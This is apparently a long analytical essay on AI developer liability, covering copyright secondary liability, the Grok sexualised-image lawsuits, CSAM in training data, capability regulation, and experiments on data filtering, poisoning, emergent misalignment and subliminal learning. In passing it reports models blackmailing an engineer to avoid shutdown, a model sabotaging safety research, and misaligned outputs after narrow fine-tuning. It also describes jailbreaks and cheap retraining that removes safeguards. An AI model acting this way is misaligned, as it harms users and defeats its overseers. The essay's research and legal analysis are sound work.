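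Grokster, which distributed file-sharing software, tried to rely on the same rule. People could use the software to share any file, but mostly used it for copyrighted music and films. In *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Studios, Inc. v. Grokster, Ltd* (2005), Justice Souter wrote for the Court that anyone who distributes a device "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright" is liable for the infringements that result. The Court inferred that object because Grokster and a similar company had courted former users of Napster, an earlier file-sharing service, had not tried to build filters to reduce infringement, and earned more from advertising as use of the software grew. The lack of filters would not have been enough by itself.

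In the 2026 case, Sony was a plaintiff instead of the defendant. Its music business and other record labels sued Cox Communications, an internet provider, after sending it more than 163,000 notices about subscribers who were sharing music illegally. Over the two years in question, Cox cut off 32 subscribers for repeat infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the labels $1 billion.

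All nine justices ruled for Cox. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that a company is now liable for contributing to a user's infringement only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. Knowing that some customers infringe is not enough. A copyright owner can prove intent by showing that the company either encouraged infringement, as in *Grokster*, or tailored the service to infringement, meaning that the service has no substantial lawful use.

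The law professor Tyler Ochoa points out in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that appeal courts had for more than 50 years also held companies liable if they knew of an infringement and materially contributed to it. Seven justices appear to have abolished that test. Justices Sotomayor and Jackson would have kept a form of liability for aiding and abetting, but they agreed that Cox should win because it could not tell who in a household, hospital or university had used the connection to infringe.

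### When the developer keeps running the tool

The *Sony* rule suits an open-weight developer fairly well because the developer, like Sony after a sale, has no control over its product once it is released. The rule suits a company that runs its own chatbot less well, since that company can monitor its users and cut off their access.

Ochoa criticises the majority in *Cox* for overlooking this difference between a product and a continuing service. An American judge, Sidney Stein, had already relied on it in April 2025, when he let newspapers proceed with a contributory infringement claim against OpenAI and Microsoft. He did so partly because the companies had a much more active "ongoing relationship" with users than the defendants in *Sony* and *Grokster*, according to the Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *A Review of the NYT v. Microsoft AI-Copyright Ruling*. That December, he let the publisher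 Ziff Davis bring a similar claim, holding that OpenAI did not need to know of specific infringements if widely publicised examples had put it on notice (Stein, 2025, *In re* OpenAI).

*Cox* removed the basis for both rulings. The New York Times dropped its contributory claim against OpenAI in June 2026. In August, Stein permanently dismissed the newspapers' claims that OpenAI and Microsoft had materially contributed to users' infringement, and refused to let the newspapers add new theories against Microsoft (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim*, 2026).

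For this kind of claim, a developer's ability to monitor its users now has very little effect on its liability. One benefit is that a company does not become liable merely by monitoring misuse, but the rule also gives it no reason to act on what it finds.

*Cox* concerns liability for someone else's infringement, but copyright owners can also sue for direct infringement, as Ziff Davis has done against OpenAI over both training and its models' outputs. Unlike an internet provider, which carries files its customers choose, a model produces the text itself. The Munich court used similar reasoning when it held OpenAI, rather than the user, responsible for reproducing song lyrics. If an American court agreed, the chatbot's many lawful uses would be no defence to a claim of direct infringement.

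Publishers Weekly's *SCOTUS's Cox Ruling May Open New Door for Publishers Fighting AI LLMs* argues that *Cox* could help authors, because developers build models to fulfil requests such as writing in the style of Cormac McCarthy, while Cox did not build its network for piracy. The contrast is fair, but it supports a claim of direct infringement better than a claim that the service is tailored to infringement. A general-purpose model also writes business letters and computer code, and imitating a novelist's style does not necessarily infringe copyright.

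Vicarious liability also survives. It applies to a company that can supervise the infringer and profits directly from the infringement, even if the company doesn't know about it. A chatbot company could easily meet the first condition, but direct profit is harder to show, because an appeals court had already found that Cox's flat monthly fee was not a direct profit from piracy. A developer that charges for each image would be more exposed than one that sells a flat subscription.

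Early rulings suggest that the outcome depends heavily on how narrowly a claimant defines the tool. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How courts are starting to apply Cox* (2026) describes a suit by authors against the chip company NVIDIA, which offers a software toolkit for building language models. The toolkit has lawful uses, but the authors targeted particular scripts in it that allegedly existed only to download and prepare a dataset containing pirated books. In May 2026 a judge let the claim proceed. By the same logic, a claimant might sue over one mode of an image generator instead of the whole model.

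Another court let a photographer sue Twitter for allegedly ignoring more than 100 notices about his pictures, reasoning that Cox, by contrast, had at least tried to discourage infringement. That reasoning is hard to reconcile with the Supreme Court's statement that knowledge is not enough, and higher courts may not accept it.

Disney, Warner Bros. and NBCUniversal are invoking the exception for encouragement against Midjourney, which makes an image generator. Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reports their argument that *Cox* still allows such claims. Midjourney replied in August 2026 that the studios had identified no "clear" and "affirmative" encouragement, according to MLex's *Midjourney replies, supports of judgment vs. Disney, Warner US copyright claims* (2026).

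### When a user's wrongdoing breaks the chain

*Sony* and *Cox* are copyright rulings, but a person injured by someone's misuse of a model would normally sue the developer for negligence or a defective product. The developer would answer that the user's wrongful act was a superseding cause, meaning a later act that relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability.

A crime by someone else does not automatically break the chain of causation. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), if the risk of someone's misconduct is what makes the defendant's conduct careless, that misconduct does not excuse the defendant when it happens. For example, if a landlord has a duty to repair the lock on a building where burglaries are common and fails to do so, a burglary does not excuse the landlord, because the duty existed to keep burglars out.

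An AI developer's responsibility should therefore depend on what the missing safeguard was for and how much the user did to get around the others. A developer whose model carries out a plainly unlawful request has a weak argument against being held responsible. An open-weight developer has a much stronger one if a user retrained the model to remove its refusals, then planned and committed a crime with it.

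Misuse through jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, may or may not be foreseeable. The first person to discover a jailbreak may have done something the developer could not reasonably have expected. Once users are sharing it openly and the developer knows, further use is easy to foresee, and the question becomes how quickly the developer should have responded.

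Even when the chain of causation is unbroken, the claim may fail because a determined user could have got the same help from another model or a search engine. The court may also divide the loss, so a developer that fails to prove a superseding cause may still pay only a share.

### The sexualised images made with Grok

Grok is a chatbot built by Elon Musk's company xAI, which has since become SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI). People can use it on the social network X or through its own app and website. In December 2025 the company gave all users tools to generate and edit images. They could reply to a photograph on X, tag Grok and ask it to alter the image. By January, users had made large numbers of sexualised images of real people, mostly women, without their consent. Some of the images appeared to depict children.

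Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*, reports the most widely used estimate of the scale, which comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. From a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok had generated, the group estimated that users created and posted about 3 million sexualised images on X between 29 December and 8 January, including 23,000 that appeared to depict children.

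The estimate for children is based on roughly 100 images in the sample, so chance alone could make it about a fifth too high or too low. Misjudging people's ages could add further error. But even a much lower estimate would mean thousands of images in 11 days.

Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily banned Grok. In January 2026 the British communications regulator Ofcom, California's attorney general and the European Commission each opened an investigation.

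The company first limited image generation to paying users. This made users easier to identify, but it also meant that the company earned money from any misuse that continued. Virginia's attorney general later wrote that it "simply made that generation profitable". On 14 January the company said it had stopped the Grok account on X from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes. According to Virginia's complaint, people could still make such images through the separate app and website.

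Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceXSI, X and related companies on 23 November 2026. Several of Virginia's allegations, reported in AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images made with AI* (2026), resemble the evidence in *Grokster*. The state says the company advertised a "spicy mode" built to produce nudity and left out safeguards that most large developers use. It also cites Grok's published system prompt, which included an instruction to "assume good intent" and a statement that words such as "teenage" did not necessarily mean a person was underage.

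SpaceXSI answers that the people responsible deliberately broke its terms of service and worked hard to bypass its protections. It says it promptly tightened those protections, and that classifiers now check every prompt before Grok generates an image and every image afterwards. It has brought at least three federal suits against users.

Some users undoubtedly did what the company says, and they remain responsible for it. Whether their misuse is also a defence to the company's own liability depends on how much effort it took. If a plain request was enough in early January, users had little protection to get round. The classifiers also suggest that a better safeguard was possible, though the company could reply that it built them only after learning how people were misusing the tool.

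Oregon also relies on an increase in the reports of suspected child exploitation that X and xAI sent to the national clearinghouse, from 116,850 in December to 220,234 in January. The increase fits the state's account, but better detection would also produce more reports, and the figures cover all suspected exploitation, not only images made with Grok.

Both states sued under consumer protection law. They accuse the companies of misleading the public about their safeguards, and Oregon also accuses them of hiding known risks and acting unconscionably. As in the states' suits against OpenAI, a deception claim depends on the company's own statements, so it largely avoids the argument that users' actions break the chain of causation. Virginia seeks $2,500 for each wilful violation, which would not by itself compensate anyone in the pictures. No court has yet tested either state's allegations.

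People depicted in the images have to bring their own claims. Chen (2026), in *Another woman joins lawsuit accusing Grok of generating CSAM*, reports that a fourth claimant joined one such suit in August, alleging that someone had used Grok to turn her childhood photographs into child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The Take It Down Act of 2025, a separate federal statute, requires platforms to remove nonconsensual intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request. That duty covers hosting, so it can limit how far an image spreads but does not require a developer to change its model.

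### Illegal images in training data

All these claims concern what Grok produced or what the company said about it. Another suit alleges that xAI trained Grok on child abuse images and that the model recreated the abuse of the people in them, according to Tech Times UK's *Grok Allegedly Trained on Child Abuse Images* (2026). Such training could be unlawful even if Grok had never generated a picture.

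The best-documented example of illegal images in training data is LAION-5B, a dataset published in 2022 by the German non-profit LAION. Developers used it to train image generators, including early versions of Stable Diffusion. It contained about 5.85 billion entries, each pairing a caption with a link to an image. Developers downloaded the images from these links because LAION did not distribute them.

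In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory published *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*. Researchers cannot lawfully collect child sexual abuse images to inspect them, so Thiel relied largely on digital fingerprints of known material and sent likely matches to child protection organisations for checking. He found 3,226 suspected entries in the training data, and outside organisations confirmed about 1,000 of them. The true number was probably higher, because many links were already dead and fingerprints detect only known images.

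The suspected entries amounted to about one in 1.8 million. A copyright dispute over so small a share might be worth very little, but American law makes it a crime to knowingly possess even one such image. Fair use is not a defence, and it does not matter whether the possessor wanted the image for training, whether the model learned anything from it, or whether a filter blocks every unlawful output.

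The word "knowingly" protects a developer that downloaded billions of images without knowing that some were illegal. Thiel's report made it much harder for anyone who kept an unchecked copy to claim ignorance. LAION withdrew the dataset and in August 2024 released a new version with 2,236 links removed. Developers who already had the images had to clean or delete their copies.

Someone who was a child when depicted in such an image may also be able to sue. A federal statute lets victims of these offences claim their actual losses or a fixed sum of $150,000. The claimant would have to show that the developer committed the offence, including that it knew what it had, and that this injured her. She would not have to find a harmful output, because the liability arises entirely from the training data. This works because holding the material is itself unlawful and investigators can match it against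 a list.

Deleting illegal images from a dataset does not change the weights of a model already trained on them. US federal law counts stored data that a computer can convert into an image as a depiction, so if a model had memorised an illegal picture, a court might have to decide whether its weights contain a copy, as the Munich court did for song lyrics. A model that had memorised no illegal pictures might still be able to generate new abuse images from what it had learned from lawful ones. Experiments are needed to determine how far filtering the training data removes an ability.

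Anyone who tests a model for that ability may commit an offence if the test succeeds. In November 2025, the British government proposed letting authorised organisations carry out such tests.

### Laws on what a model is able to do

The rules described so far usually apply after someone has taken, made or published something. A newer group of laws gives developers duties before any misuse. These laws mainly cover help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, serious cyberattacks, and models that escape their developers' control.

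California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heavier duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a framework explaining how they decide whether a model has abilities that could cause a catastrophe and what they will do about it. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if life is in imminent danger.

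SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The images made with Grok would fall outside that definition, no matter how many people they harmed.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature's original bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that replaced this ban with duties close to California's, though developers will have only 72 hours to report an incident. The ban would have been a much stronger rule about capability, because a developer could have broken it even if it had published an excellent framework and fully followed it.

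In the EU, the AI Act imposes extra duties on general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has them. The safety and security chapter of a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how to comply. Signatories assess their models for the dangers that also concern California and for harmful manipulation. They decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and report serious incidents. Companies that do not sign must comply with the AI Act another way. xAI signed this chapter but not the code's chapters on transparency and copyright.

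The US federal government has taken a less formal approach. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But that same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the result is licensing in practice. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders cannot easily judge which abilities cause concern.

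| Measure | What triggers it | Sanction | New right to damages for victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | More than 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Up to $1 million per violation | None |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Similar thresholds | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | None |
| AI Act and safety chapter (EU) | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |
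| Pre-release access (US) | The government's interest in a leading model | None in a voluntary scheme, though officials have used export controls | None |

These measures may still help an injured person indirectly. A published framework records what the developer considered a reasonable precaution, so a claimant could use the developer's failure to follow it as evidence of negligence. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and in this respect it resembles the consumer protection claims against SpaceXSI. Complying with one of these laws does not prove that a developer took reasonable care.

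Critics argue that governments should regulate uses instead of abilities. The computer scientist Andrew Ng compares AI to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and argues that the law should regulate the bomb. This is close to the reasoning in *Sony*. On this view, a rule about the motor burdens every lawful user to stop a few criminals, and it burdens open-weight developers most because they can't control how their models are used after release.

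Others object to the way these laws identify dangerous models. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill, SB 1047, in 2024, he warned that focusing on the largest models could create a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. Training computation is easy to count before release, but it reflects a model's expense more directly than its ability. A developer that trains more efficiently can build an equally capable model and stay below the threshold.

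Supporters reply that a rule about misuse comes too late when the harm could be an epidemic. The criminal may be dead or unable to pay, and the damage could exceed what any developer is worth. The developer is also the first, and often the only one, to see what a new model can do, so outsiders depend on it to test the model and report the results. The revenue threshold spares small companies from the heaviest duties.

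Supporters have the stronger case on testing and disclosure, which cost a large company little and do not restrict lawful users. Stopping a release is harder to justify. Supporters would need to show that the model adds substantially to what a criminal could already do, and that a less restrictive measure, such as a filter or limits on who can use the model, would not be enough.

The EU tried to avoid that choice in its response to Grok. Amendments to the AI Act, approved in June 2026, ban systems built to generate child abuse images or intimate images of real people without their consent. They also ban systems supplied without reasonable measures to prevent such images. Companies had until 2 December to comply. A general image editor that could be misused can therefore stay on the market, but its provider may no longer wait for complaints before adding safeguards. Regulators will have to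 decide what counts as a reasonable measure for an open-weight model, since any user can remove its safeguards.

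## How far training data determines harmful outputs: the experiments

A claimant who blames training data for what a model later did has to show that the developer could have foreseen what the model would learn from the data, and that different data would have prevented the harm. Researchers have tested both points by training models with and without suspect documents, training others on data that looks harmless, and trying to trace a given answer to the documents behind it. Removing data works fairly well for keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model, but is much less reliable for controlling how the model behaves.

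### Removing dangerous knowledge

Retraining a model without a group of documents is the most direct way to learn what those documents contribute. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* for biology text that could be relevant to weapons. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens, using the full dataset for one model and filtered versions for the others. The strictest filter dropped every document that contained several terms from a list of suspect words, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. A gentler version used a small classifier late in training to keep documents that only looked suspicious. The classifier needed less than 1% as much computation as the training.

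To measure the effect of filtering, the researchers used WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about facts that are fairly harmless in themselves but related to dangerous work. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the questions right, so the researchers dropped those that other models could answer from the options alone. They also added a harder test, in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder test. Filtering also lowered the score on the multiple-choice questions, but by less than the best post-training methods did. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities, such as common-sense reasoning.

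A study at Anthropic found a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to remove harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They trained models in pairs, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data, with the same number of examples for each. Filtering reduced accuracy on the harmful questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant drop on ordinary tests. Random guessing would score 25%, so the researchers counted only the part of the score above that:

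(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33%

The filtered model therefore kept about two thirds of the knowledge that the test could detect. The gap between the two studies' results is hard to interpret because the studies used different models, filters and tests, and O'Brien and colleagues deliberately erred on the side of removing too much.

In the Anthropic study, the classifier that best identified harmful sample documents needed too much compute to run on the whole dataset, so the researchers tried using it to recheck documents flagged by a classifier that needed less. The model trained on the data filtered this way scored slightly higher on the harmful questions than the unfiltered model, possibly because the sample documents were machine-written and differed from real ones. This result would be awkward for a court, because a developer could choose its filter carefully, on the best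 evidence it had, and get no benefit from it.

Later work suggests that filtering becomes more effective as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. They compared removing whole documents with removing individual tokens, since a mostly harmless article may contain one dangerous sentence. After token filtering, their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. After document filtering, the fraction was about one thirtieth. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

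Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, saw the same trend in models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. They removed viral proteins from the training data and compared filtered and unfiltered models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights. On one prediction task, the filtered models' gain from the increase in size was only 36% of the unfiltered models' gain for viral proteins, compared with 99% for other proteins.

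These matched comparisons are better evidence of a workable alternative design than most claimants will have. But the developer can still answer that filtering can make a model less useful. Mohri and Duchi (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, found that large models with enough training benefit even from text that developers usually discard as poor. They studied quality filters, not safety filters, but a broad safety filter also discards useful text. To remove everything useful to a weapons maker, a developer might have to remove a good deal of ordinary biology from the training data, and the model would then be less helpful to medical researchers.

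### What fine-tuning and prompts can restore

Filtering training data matters most for open-weight models, because their developers cannot rely on an output filter. But users can still train such a model on the subject that was filtered out.

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of related biology text. The models resisted this more than ten times as well as models that had only post-training safeguards. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopaedia articles did not bring the filtered knowledge back, but it quickly undid one of the post-training safeguards. A business that relies on such a safeguard could therefore remove it by accident when adapting a model for innocent reasons.

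The protection looks weaker when measured in money. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that someone who already had suitable text could reverse O'Brien and colleagues' filter with less than $100 of computing time. They restored the lost performance of their own protein models for about $80 at most. O'Brien and colleagues had already argued that the text is the expensive part, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to produce. That argument is stronger for specialist knowledge than for information a person could collect from public sources.

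In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to make the protection last longer. They filtered medical documents out of the training data, then used some of them at regular intervals during pretraining to adjust the weights so that the model got worse at predicting medical text. The table shows how much medical text each version of their largest model, with about 1 billion weights, needed before it matched a model trained on unfiltered data.

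| Method | Fine-tuning tokens needed to catch up |
|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.10 million |
| Filtering, then unlearning with RMU | 0.15 million |
| Filtering individual tokens | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million |

Suppression increased the effort about twentyfold, with little loss elsewhere. But 2.09 million tokens is still only about 0.01% of the text used in pretraining.

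These figures are relevant to whether a user's wrongdoing breaks the chain of causation. Filtering helps the developer argue that it does, because a criminal then has to gather specialist text and retrain the model. But the retraining takes little computing power, which weakens the argument because it makes the attack easy for a developer to foresee.

However, a model can be given missing information without retraining. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers and asked them with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, the filtered models did well. Filtering had removed facts from the weights, but the models could still use facts in the prompt, and a chatbot with web search can find such a passage itself. They add that a person with the same search tool could have found it too, which limits how much the model contributes.

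A claimant who sues over a chatbot with web access would therefore have to establish whether the harmful answer came from the weights or from a page the chatbot had just retrieved. If it came from the page, better training data would not have prevented it. A post-training method called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful subjects, did stop the models from using the abstracts. But none of the defences, alone or combined, withstood every attack the researchers tried.

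### Knowledge and conduct

Filtering training data has worked less well against bad behaviour than against dangerous facts. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tried to build safety into a model from the start through several steps, including filtering harmful text with a classifier. O'Brien and colleagues tested filtered models from that project and found that they did not consistently resist attacks better than unfiltered ones.

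O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because a model can learn a precise technical fact only from the few documents that contain it. Rudeness, or a willingness to help with a crime, requires no particular fact, so a model can pick it up from almost any text. A model may even need some exposure to bad behaviour to recognise and refuse it. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the results so far.

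It also fits one of the researchers' failures. They expected training on deliberately false biology to suppress the real knowledge further, but it often improved the filtered models' scores, perhaps because the false documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

### Narrow training, broad misconduct

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant supplied code with security flaws and didn't mention them. On a set of eight open questions unrelated to code, the model then gave misaligned answers about a fifth of the time, including that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, meaning that training on one narrow fault had made the model behave badly in general.

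In *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, one of the researchers describes two controls. The misalignment disappeared when the training examples contained secure code, and basically disappeared when the user in each example had asked for insecure code and given a reason. The harm depended on what the examples implied about the assistant's motives. A filter that looked only for insecure code would have rejected both datasets that contained it, although only one made the model misaligned.

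*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists replications of the effect in models of different families and sizes, after fine-tuning on bad advice, after reinforcement learning, and even after training on harmless data. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans describes a model at Anthropic that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. When the company used it on real safety research code, it tried to sabotage the work.

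*Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises one proposed explanation, that a general tendency to misbehave is a simpler and more stable thing for a model to learn than a habit of writing flawed code while otherwise behaving well. If so, the developer's narrow dataset only starts the misbehaviour, and most of it comes from the model's earlier training.

The strength of the effect varies widely, which limits what a court can infer from any one experiment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* stresses that the reported rate of misalignment depends on the dataset, the model and the training method, and that two models with the same overall rate can misbehave in different ways. An expert could not simply apply Betley and colleagues' figure for GPT-4o to another company's chatbot.

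Larger models may be more susceptible to harmful training data. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* tested 24 models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights and found that the larger ones learned harmful behaviour from less exposure to bad data. Data poisoning usually means that an attacker has planted the bad examples, but one of the paper's scenarios involved no attacker, only a developer that had curated its data imperfectly.

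### Data with nothing visibly wrong in it

Alex Cloud and colleagues (2025) showed that a model can acquire a trait from data in which a reviewer would see no sign of it. They instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned another copy of the same original model, the "student", on those lists. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. The researchers called this subliminal learning, and it occurred only when the teacher and student had started from the same model.

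The developer could not have detected the risk by inspecting the numbers, but would have known, or could have recorded, which model generated them. A court that wanted to hold someone responsible for such data would do better to examine its source than its content.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that the same data can also be harmless in one dataset and harmful in another. In their main experiment, a teacher model that answered only in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A student model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. A new student was trained on these lists plus 100,000 ordinary ones, which the original model had written for users with other names or no name. It answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

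The same thing happened with other traits. The table gives the results for one model, Qwen3-8B, when the prompt included the feature that marked the suspect examples in training.

| Suspect training examples | Trait | Without clean data | With clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of numbers from a German-speaking teacher | Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Bird names that have fallen out of use | Talks like someone from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
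| Answers that game a test instead of doing the task | Gives misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple statistical model. When every example contains both a list of numbers and the name Michael, the examples don't show which of the two is linked to German, and training tends to link it to the list task. The German then doesn't appear in ordinary conversation, which involves no lists. The clean examples contain lists but no trace of the German teacher, so they rule out the link to the task and leave the link to the name.

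The misalignment result is the weakest of the three, and all of these models are small. But the finding undermines the common practice of checking a suspicious batch of data by testing it alone. A supplier could honestly report that its examples had no effect in testing, and those examples could still create a hidden fault once a customer mixed them with its own data.

In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

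### Data that improves conduct

Training on one thing can also improve behaviour elsewhere. Anthropic had found that its Claude 4 models, like other companies' models, sometimes did alarming things in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, looked for training data that would prevent this.

In experiments on older Claude models, researchers trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The model's own misbehaviour on one test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, even though it had practised giving advice rather than acting. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and stories about AI systems that behave well also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the score on that test but not the results of separate audits.

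A claimant could use this to argue that a developer should have chosen better data as well as screening out bad data. But the most obvious remedy, training the model on the test itself, failed, which shows how easily a developer could wrongly believe that it had fixed a problem. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly".

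### What a developer could have foreseen

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, measured how foreseeable the effects of training data are. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and recorded which of 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and sycophancy, became more common. They then had AI systems examine each dataset and predict the result without seeing the trained model.

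One measure used to score the forecasters was AUROC, the chance that a forecaster gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen case in which the misbehaviour appeared than to one in which it did not. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect forecaster 1. Leading AI models that only read a sample of the data scored between 0.48 and 0.65. A purpose-built system scored 0.80. It combined an AI auditor's reading of the data with statistics on how often each kind of misbehaviour had appeared in earlier experiments.

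On a test set with equal numbers of good and bad outcomes, the purpose-built system was right about 70% of the time. In practice, bad outcomes were less common, at about 22% of cases. Suppose that the system is right 70% of the time for both kinds of outcome, and that a developer checks 1,000 cases:

- Of the 220 cases in which misbehaviour would appear, it flags 154.
- Of the 780 in which it would not, it also flags 234.

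Only about 40% of its warnings would be correct, and it would miss 66 real problems. A developer that acted on every warning would discard a lot of good data, though ignoring one would look careless afterwards.

Using the forecasts to delete individual examples usually produced models that did better on multiple-choice tests of misbehaviour, but the benefit in longer conversations was unclear. The study is also limited as evidence about the law because it used small fine-tuning datasets of 1,000 examples and did not ask human experts, whose judgement a court would want to know about.

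Negligence law requires a defendant to foresee only the general kind of harm, not exactly how it will come about. In 2024, few developers would have expected that fine-tuning a model on insecure code could lead it to praise enslaving humans. Since Betley and colleagues published that result, developers who fine-tune on insecure code have had reason to check for wider effects. The date of training therefore matters, because each published experiment makes it harder for later developers to argue that they could not have foreseen the harm.

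A developer can also test the finished model before release instead of relying on prediction. A few open-ended questions would have revealed the problem in Betley and colleagues' model. A claimant will usually find it easier to show that a developer failed to run such a test than that it should have seen the danger in the data. But tests can miss problems too. Someone who tested Clarke and colleagues' German-speaking student model without mentioning Michael would have concluded that nothing was wrong.

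### Tracing an output back to its data

To prove causation, the ideal experiment is to train the model again without the suspect data and compare the two models' answers. If D is the full dataset and S the suspect part, the effect of S on the chance of answer y to prompt x is:

effect = P(y | x; trained on D) − P(y | x; trained on D without S)

Because training involves chance, an expert should repeat both runs several times and compare the averages. This comparison is close to the legal but-for test of whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act.

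The cost of the experiment depends on the stage of training. Fine-tuning is cheap, so an expert could test a claim about fine-tuning data by repeating the fine-tuning with and without the disputed examples, as Betley and colleagues did with secure and insecure code. Pretraining costs more. One of O'Brien and colleagues' models took roughly 2.3 × 10²² operations to train, which would cost about $75,000 at the chip prices and efficiency that Maiwald and colleagues assume. The parties to a large lawsuit could afford that. A model at the threshold in California's SB 53, 10²⁶ operations, would cost about $330 million to retrain on the same assumptions.

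For such a model, an expert would have to experiment on a smaller one, and the other side would object that the results do not apply to the larger one. The objection would have some merit, since the effects of filtering and poisoning training data vary with model size.

The alternative is to estimate the effect of a document without retraining. The usual tool is an influence function, which approximates how the probability of an answer would change if one document counted slightly more in training:

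influence of document z on answer y ≈ g(y)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

Here g(z) is the direction in which training on the document moves the weights, and g(y) is the direction that would make the answer more likely. If the two directions are similar, the document probably helped to produce the answer. H⁻¹ adjusts for how strongly the rest of the training data constrains each weight. In a large model, H is too big to calculate exactly, so researchers also approximate it.

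These estimates can be poor substitutes for retraining. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2021) found them fairly accurate for shallow neural networks but often wrong for deeper ones. Bae and colleagues (2022) found that in modern networks they match retraining badly, and come closer to predicting how the finished model would change if someone adjusted it slightly to fit the document less well. That helps an engineer decide where to look, but a court needs to know what would have happened if the developer had left the document out.

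Even an accurate estimate may not point to anything a claimant can complain about. Rathi and Radford note that some documents improve a model's grasp of a subject without containing any knowledge of it. They also recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned basic French from English web pages that happened to include a few French phrases. Ruis and colleagues found that simple arithmetic draws a little from each of many documents. If a model can learn the same thing from a thousand documents, removing any one changes almost nothing, so none passes the but-for test alone. A claimant would have to challenge a whole category of documents, such as the one O'Brien and colleagues removed.

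Clarke and colleagues' results create the opposite difficulty. Their student would not have answered in German if either the 5,000 suspect lists or the 100,000 clean lists had been missing. Both sets therefore pass the but-for test, although the clean lists are ordinary data that any developer might use. If one developer assembled everything, a court can treat the mixture as that developer's act and ask whether the developer tested the result. If one company sold the suspect lists and another added the clean ones, the experiment would prove that both contributed, but not which of them had been careless.

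## What each rule leads developers to spend money on

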